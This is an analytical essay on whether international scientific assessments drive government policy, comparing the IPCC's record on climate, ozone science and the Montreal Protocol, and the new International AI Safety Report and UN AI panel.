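# Can an international scientific consensus on AI safety drive government policy? The record of climate, nuclear and AI assessments

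## What would it mean for a scientific consensus to drive policy?

An international scientific assessment is a structured review in which experts from many countries summarize existing research to inform government decisions. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government, with the support of twenty-eight countries and the European Union, commissioned a similar assessment of artificial intelligence, which became the International AI Safety Report. The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

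The belief behind these commissions is that a shared, science-based picture of the world is a first step toward collective action. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) makes this argument and says that past progress on climate and radiation depended on such a picture, but that having one does not guarantee cooperation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a stronger claim when the UN panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, saying, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Taken literally, that is too strong, since governments regulate many things on poor evidence. The weaker claim that agreed science makes action more likely could well be true, and it is the one worth testing.

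Whether scientific consensus drives policy matters because assessments take time. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* reports that setting up the IPCC took almost ten years, and that its first report came out two years after that. When the article came out in late 2024, a few months before the first full AI safety report, some people in the industry expected human-level AI within about three years. The time is well spent if agreed science moves governments, but if it mostly doesn't, governments gain little by waiting for it.

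### What experts can agree on

People use "consensus" to mean at least four things: agreement on findings, research priorities, policy recommendations, or a call to act.

The International AI Safety Report is an example of agreement, or near agreement, on findings. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarise what researchers know about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than thirty countries and international organisations. They make no specific policy recommendations, and their advisory panel endorses no policy. The Singapore Consensus of 2025 is an example of agreement on research priorities, in which researchers set out the technical safety problems they thought most worth working on. Priorities can be easier to agree on, since people need only concede that they don't know something yet.

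Pouget and colleagues recommend that the UN run a slow, broad assessment with heavy government involvement, and that a separate body publish a faster yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. The paper has twenty-four authors and carries a notice that authorship does not imply agreement with every point. The 2023 open letters that presented AI as a possible threat to human existence are calls to act, which are blunter than policy recommendations. Their signatories endorse urgency but may agree on very little about what exactly to do.

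People who agree on the findings may still be far from agreeing on a policy. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts on AI too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its citizens exposed to serious harm. Two ministers could accept the whole report and still choose opposite policies because they disagree about which mistake is worse. More research would narrow their disagreement only if it greatly changed the odds of either mistake.

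Climate politics has the same gap. The Green European Journal's *Why the IPCC Can’t Escape Climate Politics* attributes the IPCC's difficulties less to missing information than to disputes over how to interpret findings and turn them into policy. In AI, the split over action was plain by November 2026, when The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* described leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX as urging a slowdown, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta as wanting to continue at full speed. These executives have companies to run, so their disagreement is poor evidence of what scientists think, but very likely all of them had access to the findings.

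Experts who agree on findings can still disagree about emphasis, which is often what a politician takes away from a long document. Pouget and colleagues mention that the Irish representative on the expert panel for the interim AI report of 2024 filed a short dissent, complaining that the report's general tone was "excessively negative".

### Five levels of policy effect

"Drive" is as loose a word as "consensus". A minister who mentions a report in a speech and a company that cancels a product because of it have both responded to the report, but the effects differ in size. A five-level scale distinguishes them.

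1. Officials cite the document. The Australian Department of Industry's page *International AI safety report 2026*, updated in June 2026, presents the AI report as scientific information to support informed policymaking.
2. The document sets an agenda or creates a forum. Scientists who met at Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985 to discuss the warming climate set off the activity that led to the IPCC.
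3. Governments make non-binding commitments. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country decides for itself how far to cut its emissions.
4. Governments adopt binding rules. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 contained binding emission cuts.
5. Conduct changes. In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards, after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

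These examples illustrate what each level looks like. They do not establish whether a consensus document was responsible, and in the last example the companies were reacting to their own test results.

The levels run from weaker to stronger, but a policy need not pass through them in order. Those AI companies changed their conduct mostly without a binding rule, and a state can ratify a binding rule and then break it. Some cases also fall between levels. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Publishing a plan is a kind of conduct, but it is also only a promise, which is tested when following the plan would go against the company's interests.

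Level 1 deserves particular suspicion because a government can invoke a report for different reasons that look identical in a speech. The report may have changed its thinking, but the government may also be justifying a decision it had already made, or pointing to research still under way as a reason not to act yet.

Scholars who study how research is used have older scales of this type. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, by Landry and colleagues, uses one with six stages: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. In its evidence from the social sciences, the main barrier was the first stage, because much research was never transmitted to anyone who might use it. International assessments mostly avoid that problem, because governments order them, nominate experts to them and receive the results at a summit. The later stages are probably harder for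 these assessments.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Suppose a government passes a law a year after a major report. The report may have persuaded the legislators, or people may be giving it some of the credit for a law that would have passed anyway.

The climate record shows how hard it is to tell whether a scientific consensus caused a policy. In De Pryck and Hulme (2022), *Part V*, the section on influence in a book about the IPCC, Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist call it far too simple to say that each IPCC report produced a political result, with the first assessment leading to the UN climate convention, the second to Kyoto, and so on up to Paris. Their chapter sets out the dispute over this account. Shardul Agrawala argued in 1998 that neither the convention nor Kyoto would have been possible without the IPCC. As indirect evidence, he pointed out that the fossil fuel industry paid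 lobby groups to look for weaknesses in the reports. Reiner Grundmann answered in 2006 that it is difficult to distinguish cause from effect with so many other factors at work. Kari De Pryck went further and argued that people assert the direct causal link rather than demonstrate it, and that the link has become part of the IPCC's image of itself.

Agrawala's point about the lobbyists is a good one, but it shows only that the industry feared the reports would have influence. Firms guard against many things that never happen, so the lobbying doesn't show that the reports had that influence.

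A British episode from November 2026 has the same problem on a smaller scale. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests advanced AI, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. Its main conclusion, which the institute called highly uncertain, was that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Also on 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a commitment to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. So far this looks like levels 1 and 2.

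But Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November. The week before, a cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He may well have set up the committee without the letter. He asked the institute to publish it that afternoon, which is consistent with his having already decided to make the case it supported. The letter was also national advice, with no international consensus behind it. On level 4, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported two days later that the government would seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation.

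Timing is the easiest evidence to check. If governments had settled on a rule before a report appeared, they cannot have got it from the report. But a rule that came after a report wasn't necessarily influenced by it.

Drafting histories are better evidence, since they show when a clause entered a text and sometimes who put it there. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues recommended that the UN launch periodic scientific reports on AI, and a year later the General Assembly created a panel to write them. The panel was coming anyway, which the dates alone would not show. As Pouget and colleagues pointed out, drafts of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that UN members were then negotiating, already proposed such a panel. Any influence the paper had would have to show in how the panel works, because the paper had asked for reports that scientists and governments write together.

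Citations in legal texts can confirm that sort of lineage. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, opens by recalling the 2024 resolution to which the Compact is an annex, which traces the panel to a bargain among states. But such citations are fairly weak evidence, because drafters fill preambles with references that nobody contested. An operative clause that copies a threshold or a definition from a scientific report would be much stronger evidence.

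Officials' testimony is another source of evidence. Officials know things that no document records, such as which argument changed a minister's mind. But they also have reasons to credit science for choices they made on other grounds, and scientists have every reason to believe them. Testimony is most useful when it is awkward for the person giving it, or when private papers from the time support it.

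The most useful comparison is between governments that studied the report closely and those that ignored it. If both groups adopted similar rules at about the same time, something else probably led to the rules, such as a shared scare or pressure from trading partners. But governments already keen to regulate are more likely to send experts, attend the launch and quote the findings, so a difference in rules between the two groups may only reflect how keen they were at the start.

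### Two pictures of science and policy

The simple account of the IPCC rests on what scholars call the linear model, in which scientists establish the facts and pass them to governments, which then act. In the stronger version, political action cannot begin until the knowledge is there. Lidskog and Sundqvist find this model in the IPCC's understanding of itself and in much of the commentary. The model also appears in writing about AI. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading machine-learning conference organise a consensus process like the IPCC's, describes the six IPCC reports as each "closely tied to high-level international climate policy".

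The linear picture appeals to scientists because it implies that when policy stalls, they should produce more evidence or explain it better. But if policy is supposed to follow from science, anyone who dislikes the policy has a motive to attack the science, and people end up arguing about data when they disagree about money or fairness.

In the two-way picture, governments help shape both the questions and the institutions that answer them. The IPCC is a clear case, because governments design and approve its reports. Governments agreed in the Paris Agreement to pursue efforts to hold warming to 1.5 °C, and only then asked the IPCC to report on that goal. The panel accepted, though Lidskog and Sundqvist note that few studies had examined how to reach it. The request was partly meant to help countries prepare their national pledges, so the report both resulted from policy and contributed to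 it. *A model at its limits*, a study of the IPCC from the inside, describes itself as part of about thirty years of social science research, most of which treats the panel as a place where science and politics produce each other.

Governments have shaped AI assessments too. Britain alone set the procedures for the first AI report, and it gave full editorial control to the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The experts who wrote the 2026 edition had full discretion over its content. But governments had already chosen the subject, advanced AI and its risks, and staff of Britain's AI Security Institute served in the secretariat. A government can strongly influence an assessment by choosing its topic, even if it edits none of the text. This is not always a defect. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations'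 *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. He thinks the institution will decline if it loses either.

The two-way picture is a more accurate description, but it makes the causal problem worse. If governments commission a report because they already intend to act, that intention leads to both the report and the later law, and the report may have contributed nothing to the law. The two-way picture also suggests effects that the linear picture would miss. Pouget and colleagues think building a consensus is politically valuable in itself, because participants take what they learn into other negotiations and domestic policymaking. An assessment could then influence a government before publication and without being cited.

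### Focusing events

A disaster is often the main rival to a report as an explanation for new policy. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or near-miss that moves an issue up the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses Thomas Birkland's stricter 1997 definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must do harm or reveal possible future harm to a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at virtually the same time. *During Disaster* argues that Covid-19 does not meet this definition, even though it took over the agenda of the US Congress. Experts had expected a pandemic, and it spread everywhere over many months.

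Kingdon's theory also suggests how a report and a disaster might together change policy. He thought that policy changes when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood coincide. Statistics and other indicators can document a problem for years without winning much attention until a crisis occurs. A scientific assessment consists largely of such indicators, sometimes with solutions attached. It might be ignored until something goes wrong, and then be the only detailed account of the problem available. In that case, both the report and the accident would have contributed to the change in policy.

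The standard example of an event that changed policy is the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The standard counterexample is school shootings in the United States, which repeatedly draw attention but seldom change the law, in part because the opposing sides heavily promote their own versions of the problem. Birkland therefore speaks of "potential" focusing events, since nobody can know beforehand which ones will matter. Single events tend to achieve little, and governments more often act after a series of similar experiences. DeLeo and colleagues also warn that a new law does not prove the legislature learned anything, since many such laws just send more money to existing institutions.

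## How has the IPCC influenced climate policy?

Governments decided to create the IPCC before a heatwave and drought hit North America in the summer of 1988. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) shows that the process was under way in 1986. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, voted for an intergovernmental assessment in June 1987, and the IPCC held its first session in November 1988. The weather may have won the new panel more attention, but it can't be why governments decided to create it. The dates also contradict a 1989 account by Michael Oppenheimer, an American scientist who attended the climate workshops of the time. He wrote that expert meetings in 1987 led to a large conference in Toronto in June 1988, which gave impetus to the panel.

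### Why governments wanted their own panel

The process began when scientists met at Villach in 1985. They came mostly from rich countries and spoke only for themselves. They agreed that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring a larger rise in global temperature than any in human history, and they wanted scientists and policymakers to start examining policies together. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), saw this as a reason to pursue a climate treaty. He had just helped negotiate the Vienna Convention on ozone and hoped to repeat that success, so he wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging action.

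Before the IPCC, UNEP, the WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up a six-member Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who sat on it and later chaired the IPCC, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". It did not even have to report to the governing bodies of its three sponsors, and one observer likened its members to private consultants. The people who would have to make climate policy had little say in its priorities and knew little about what it was doing.

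In Washington, Tolba's letter went to a board of federal agencies that disagreed about the size of the problem and how to address it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the contested science first. The Department of Energy refused to treat the Villach report as grounds for a treaty because government officials had not prepared it. Agrawala suspects the department also had a pettier motive, because it had its own climate assessment under way and had lost some experts to Villach. The White House thought the evidence was inconclusive and action would be expensive. All of them could accept an intergovernmental assessment, because it would involve official experts, postpone any decision, and make an eventual treaty easier by bringing in other countries.

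Other writers put more weight on governments' desire to control the science. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* attributes the choice to the Reagan administration's fear of strong statements from independent scientists like those at the Toronto conference. That conference took place a year after the WMO's vote, so it can't explain the vote, but the worry may well have been older. According to a literature review hosted by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, governments created the panel to "reassert governmental control" over the science. The US government also did not want Tolba to run climate negotiations the way he had run the ozone negotiations.

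Another, better argument for a panel of governments was that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in De Pryck and Hulme's book on the IPCC, recounts Bolin making this argument to the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who doubted that another assessment was worth the effort. The chapter nonetheless treats American politics as the decisive factor in the panel's design.

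An Environmental Defense Fund essay, written after the panel shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, says that the IPCC exists partly thanks to "a miscalculation by the Reagan Administration". "Miscalculation" seems to describe the White House's part accurately, since it wanted delay and the panel went on to produce decades of reports, but it fits the EPA and the State Department less well because they got roughly what they had hoped for.

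Agrawala thinks the climate science of 1985 was probably at least as strong as the ozone science behind the Vienna Convention, so it could have supported a bare framework treaty without the IPCC. The obstacle was political, because serious action meant restructuring energy sectors, and no group of influential governments was pushing for a climate treaty as one had for ozone. If he is right, the IPCC's first job was more to get governments to consider findings that mostly existed already than to produce new ones.

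### How a report gets written

The IPCC's members are states, 195 of them by 2026, and they take part at both the start and the end of each assessment. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, their representatives agree on the assessment's scope and elect its scientific leaders. Experts then draft an outline, which a plenary of governments must approve before the writing begins.

Governments and organisations then nominate authors, and the Bureau, made up of the elected scientific leaders, chooses among the nominees. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* lists the selection criteria as expertise in the topic and a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. The work is unpaid. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that just over half of the lead authors and editors for the seventh assessment, now in progress, come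 from developing economies or economies in transition.

IPCC authors work in three groups. The first covers the physical science, the second the impacts of climate change and how to adapt to them, and the third ways to limit warming. Each group sends its drafts out for comment twice. In the 1995 assessment, the second group had between twenty and sixty expert reviewers for each chapter, about 700 people in total from 58 countries, and governments joined them in the second round. The Bureau and its support staff checked how the authors handled the comments. Agrawala considers this review far more thorough than an ordinary journal's.

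Authors also have to say how sure they are, using terms with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "extremely likely" at least 95 percent. A second scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. The authors settle disagreements by discussion, not by vote, and if they still disagree, they describe the competing interpretations.

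The IPCC's fixed terms for likelihood let readers follow a finding from one report to the next. The 2001 report judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. The 2007 report raised this to very likely, and the 2013 report called it extremely likely that humans were the main cause of warming since 1950. The 2021 report gave no probability and called human influence on the climate unequivocal. Governments therefore had less excuse for ignoring the finding in 2021 than in 2001.

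The final step makes the IPCC unusual. Each working group's report has a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates go through line by line with the authors until nobody objects. Delegates can ask to reword or cut a sentence, but the authors can refuse any change that the underlying chapters don't support. Those chapters run to thousands of pages, and governments accept them as a whole without negotiating the text.

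### What approval buys and costs

A government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of some scientists. Preparing to approve it also makes officials learn the subject. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 UN climate convention, told Agrawala that because the IPCC was intergovernmental, many bureaucrats had learned about the problem and become more willing to negotiate, which he thought was key to the treaty. His testimony is worth more than most because he had no obvious reason to flatter the scientists, since crediting them took some credit from his own negotiators.

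Judges have also used the reports. The clearest example is from the Netherlands, where the Supreme Court in 2019 upheld an order that the state cut emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. That figure was the bottom of a range for rich countries in the IPCC's 2007 assessment, and later UN climate decisions had repeated it. The state didn't contest the science. A figure from a scientific assessment thus became a binding obligation, which is level 4 on the scale of policy effect, and its scientific origin is far easier to trace than that of most treaties.

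The IPCC process is slow, and governments can change what its summaries say. Drafting alone took between a year and a half and two years in the 1990s, and a full assessment now takes five to seven years. For the 1995 report, authors and delegates in Madrid argued at length over the word "discernible", with Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressing for something weaker, before settling on the sentence "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". In 2014 governments removed charts from the mitigation summary that grouped countries' emissions by income. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

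More recently, the pressure has reached the planning stage. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) reports that Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, complained that delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted terms such as "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels" in working documents. Deleting a term at that stage may do more damage than softening an adjective, because authors organise years of work around the outline.

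Agrawala adds that many people see the summaries as politically negotiated, which has at times hurt their credibility. The political scientists Peter Haas and Casey Stevens go further and argue that science has more influence the more independent it is of policy. The early history of the climate issue gives them little support, because governments largely ignored the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which was more independent than the IPCC. But the group was also short of money and hastily designed, which may explain why it had so little influence.

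### The reports and the treaties

The first assessment came out in 1990, and governments signed the climate convention at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. This sequence is probably the best evidence of the IPCC's influence. Ripert's testimony supports it, as does the role of the IPCC's third working group, then in charge of "response strategies". No forum for negotiating climate policy existed in 1988, and the group served as one until formal talks began in 1991. The United States chaired the group and reportedly used the position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that further action was not urgent. Even so, delegates had begun to discuss what a treaty might contain.

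In 1990 the IPCC was certain that human emissions were raising the concentration of greenhouse gases, but it did not expect to detect the resulting warming unequivocally for a decade or more. Governments therefore signed the convention before scientists could show that the problem had clearly begun, contrary to the linear picture of science and policy. Franz's *The Development of an International Agenda* points to extreme weather in the United States and the recent success of the ozone negotiations as other reasons for action. Politics also accounts for the convention's weakest feature. It contained no binding cuts because the United States would not accept them.

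At a conference in Berlin in April 1995, governments agreed to negotiate stronger commitments, which led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The IPCC approved its second assessment, which found a "discernible" human influence on climate, at the end of 1995. The report therefore cannot have started the process that led to Kyoto, but it may have strengthened it. At a meeting in Geneva in July 1996, the American negotiator Tim Wirth accepted the report's findings and said for the first time that the United States would support binding targets. A majority of the ministers there endorsed the report.

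A year later the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound rich countries and exempted developing ones, or that seriously harmed the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol required only rich countries to cut emissions, by an average of about 5 percent from 1990 levels, and the United States never ratified it. Wirth and the senators had the same report but disagreed over who should pay, a question the report could not resolve.

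The IPCC's fourth assessment, published in 2007, called the warming of the climate unequivocal and brought the panel its Nobel Prize. Two years later, the Copenhagen summit ended without a binding agreement, though many governments had expected it to produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. The political result was worse than in 1997, even though scientific confidence had risen. Accounts that pair each report with a treaty tend to pass over the fourth assessment.

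The fifth assessment (2013–14) preceded the Paris Agreement of 2015, and the agreement's text is better evidence of influence than the timing. The assessment found that warming depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so temperatures keep rising until net emissions reach about zero. The Paris Agreement calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of this century, an idea that was absent from the Kyoto Protocol.

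The 1.5 °C goal is harder to credit to the panel, because small island states had campaigned for it since before the Copenhagen summit. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* reports that IPCC findings contributed to the goal, and those findings did describe serious harm at lower levels of warming.

Factors other than the IPCC determined the form of the Paris Agreement. China and the United States had announced targets together in November 2014, which removed the biggest obstacle. Solar and wind power were getting cheaper. Because each country chose its own emissions cuts, the American government could join without asking the Senate to approve binding ones.

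The Paris Agreement also gave the IPCC a scheduled role in the negotiations. Every five years governments hold a "global stocktake" of progress toward the agreement's goals, using IPCC reports as evidence. The first one ended in Dubai in December 2023 with an agreement to begin "transitioning away from fossil fuels", which no UN climate conference had said before. The wording commits no country to a date or a quantity, so it belongs at level 3. Civillini (2024) reports in *IPCC’s input into key UN climate review at risk* that the sixth assessment played a prominent role in informing this stocktake, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia had previously opposed strong recognition of IPCC reports in the talks.

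### The 1.5 °C report and Britain's net-zero law

The special report on 1.5 °C is the best single example, because one of its numbers can be traced far into later climate policy. Governments asked for the report in Paris, and the IPCC approved it at Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018. The report found marked differences between a world 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation and one 2 °C warmer. Coral reefs, for instance, would decline by a further 70 to 90 percent at 1.5 °C and almost entirely disappear at 2 °C. To limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Net zero means that people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they still emit.

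Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to make use of it. All four governments belonged to the panel that had just approved the summary. The American delegation had already said at Incheon that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Approving the summary line by line had not stopped these governments from distancing themselves from the findings, which they could do, and mostly did, without arguing that any particular sentence was false.

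In Britain the report had a more direct effect. The Climate Change Act of 2008 required Britain to cut emissions by 80 percent by 2050 and created the Climate Change Committee, an independent group of experts whose advice the government must obtain before changing that target. Within days of the Incheon meeting, ministers asked the committee whether the target should change. The committee recommended in May 2019 that Britain reach net zero for all greenhouse gases by 2050, and Parliament made the new target law in June.

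The committee added its own judgments to the IPCC's date. The IPCC's 2050 date was a global average for carbon dioxide alone. Greenhouse gases as a whole reach net zero later, because methane and nitrous oxide from farming are hard to eliminate. By applying the date to all gases, the committee asked Britain to move faster than the world average, and it justified this by the country's wealth and historical emissions. Neither argument is a finding of climate science. The committee also estimated the cost at 1 to 2 percent of GDP in 2050, about what Parliament had accepted in 2008 for the weaker target. A finance ministry would want that estimate before agreeing to a target, and a global assessment could not have supplied it.

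Britain would quite possibly have passed its net-zero law without the IPCC's special report, though perhaps not in 2019. Andrea Leadsom, then an energy minister, told the House of Commons in March 2016 that the government meant to put the Paris goal of net-zero emissions into law, and that the question was how, not whether, to do it. In April 2018 her successor, Claire Perry, said the government would ask the committee for advice once the IPCC had published. Large protests filled central London in April 2019, and the prime minister, Theresa May, was about to leave office when she announced the target. Sweden had passed a law for net zero by 2045 in June 2017, before the special report came out.

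On this evidence the report deserves a good deal of credit for the date in the British law and for the law's timing, since ministers openly waited for the report, but much less for the goal. Its influence also depended on a formal advisory process that most countries lacked in 2018. A British statute required ministers to take expert advice on the target, and the experts' job was to advise on Britain specifically, so the global finding could reach ministers even if none of them read the report.

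### Emissions since 1990

Global greenhouse gas emissions have risen since 1990 despite the treaties and laws meant to limit them. They grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Compounded, those rates put emissions in 2025 more than 50 percent above their level when the first assessment came out. The total for 2025 was 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. That was slightly less than in 2024, but the drop was too small to show whether emissions have peaked.

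UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report compares what countries have pledged with what the Paris goals require. In the October 2026 edition, UNEP concluded that the world can no longer hold warming to 1.5 °C without exceeding it by more than 0.1 °C. It therefore measures the gap against a new scenario in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100. The executive summary, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), gives these cuts relative to 2025:

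| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to return to 1.5 °C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |
| Needed to stay below 2 °C | 11% | 24% |
| Pledged, if countries deliver in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, and full delivery of the pledges to 2.6 °C, as Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports. A year earlier, UNEP had estimated 2.3 to 2.5 °C if the pledges were fully delivered, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UNEP report, attributed the worse outlook to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions (NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026)).

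These numbers don't prove that the assessments had no effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the IPCC. Emissions growth has slowed by about half. UNEP sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and notes that solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement. Some of the growth in solar and wind came from subsidies that governments justified by climate science, and some came from cheaper manufacturing and worries about energy supply. This makes it hard to see how anyone could measure the IPCC's contribution.

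The newest emissions data also reflect a mix of causes. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projected that fossil carbon dioxide emissions would fall 0.4 percent that year. It attributed the fall to the spread of solar and wind and to the conflict with Iran, which disrupted oil supplies. Total carbon dioxide emissions still rose, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because more forest and peat burned.

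Comparing countries gives a slightly better test of the IPCC's influence. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion. They all had the same reports, so the science cannot account for that difference. Income, growth, natural resources and domestic politics explain more of it.

### The fight over the seventh assessment

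Since January 2024, governments have failed to agree on when the IPCC should publish its next three main reports. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the first working group, says such decisions usually take minutes. The scientists in charge propose to have all three approved by September 2028, two months before the climate conference that will conclude the second global stocktake. Many rich countries, small island states and the group of least developed countries support this schedule. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) counts the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa as the sixth failure in a row, and names Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and Iran among the countries that want the second and third reports in 2029.

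Among the opponents, Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, says that a fast process would exclude scientists from countries with fewer resources, who struggle to publish in time or to take leave for unpaid work. India's representative, Thiagarajan Jayaraman, thinks it short-sighted to value the reports only for their use at one conference. Russia's economy ministry says that matching the IPCC's calendar to the negotiations threatens the panel's independence.

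Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, says that some countries are using the debate as a "stalling tactic". She may be right about some, but Kenya, which isn't a major oil producer, seems sincerely worried about inclusion. Yet the least developed countries, which have fewer scientists to spare than Saudi Arabia or Russia, want the earlier date. Zambia proposed keeping that date and protecting poorer countries in other ways, such as by ensuring that the review periods don't overlap. If inclusion were every country's main worry, that offer should have been attractive.

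In early December 2026 the panel agreed on a 2027 budget, which lets work continue on all the planned reports. It again postponed a decision on the timetable, until its next in-person meeting (Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026)). If the delay lasts, negotiators in 2028 may have to rely on reports from 2021 and 2022. These predate 2024, the first calendar year to average more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, and contain less on whether the world can reverse an overshoot.

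The dispute suggests that governments expect the reports to put pressure on them. It also shows a drawback of intergovernmental control. Because the panel decides by consensus, a few member governments can delay the evidence without disputing any of it.

### The American withdrawal

The United States, which did more than any other country to make the IPCC intergovernmental and was its biggest funder, quit the panel in January 2026. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect the same month. American officials had already stayed away from the IPCC session in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025, as Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* reported. American scientists can still publish research for the IPCC to assess, but their government no longer takes part in approving the summaries and will find it easier to disown their contents.

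The US government also undid a binding domestic rule that rested partly on the IPCC's work. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it under the Clean Air Act to regulate emissions from new cars. For the science, it relied heavily on assessments by the IPCC, the US government's climate research programme and the National Research Council. In February 2026 the agency rescinded this endangerment finding. It argued mainly that the Act had never given it the power to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change, a legal claim that another IPCC report would not answer, however confident its findings.

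## Why did ozone science lead to binding cuts sooner?

In 1987 the Reagan administration was postponing a decision on climate change, but it signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The US Senate approved the treaty without a dissenting vote. Nine years after that vote, not one senator would support a climate treaty on Kyoto's terms. Governments took two years to get from a framework convention on ozone to binding cuts in CFCs, but five years to get from a framework convention on climate to much smaller cuts in greenhouse gases.

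Governments agreed to the first cuts before researchers had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The ozone science was good, but greater certainty does not seem to explain why binding cuts came sooner.

### From spray cans to a phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

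Refrigerators and air conditioners used CFCs, but the biggest use was in aerosol cans. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that an executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone was "purely speculative". American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half anyway. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols, and Sweden, Canada and Norway adopted similar bans. These governments reached level 4, binding rules, based on a theory, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. The European Community mostly settled for voluntary codes.

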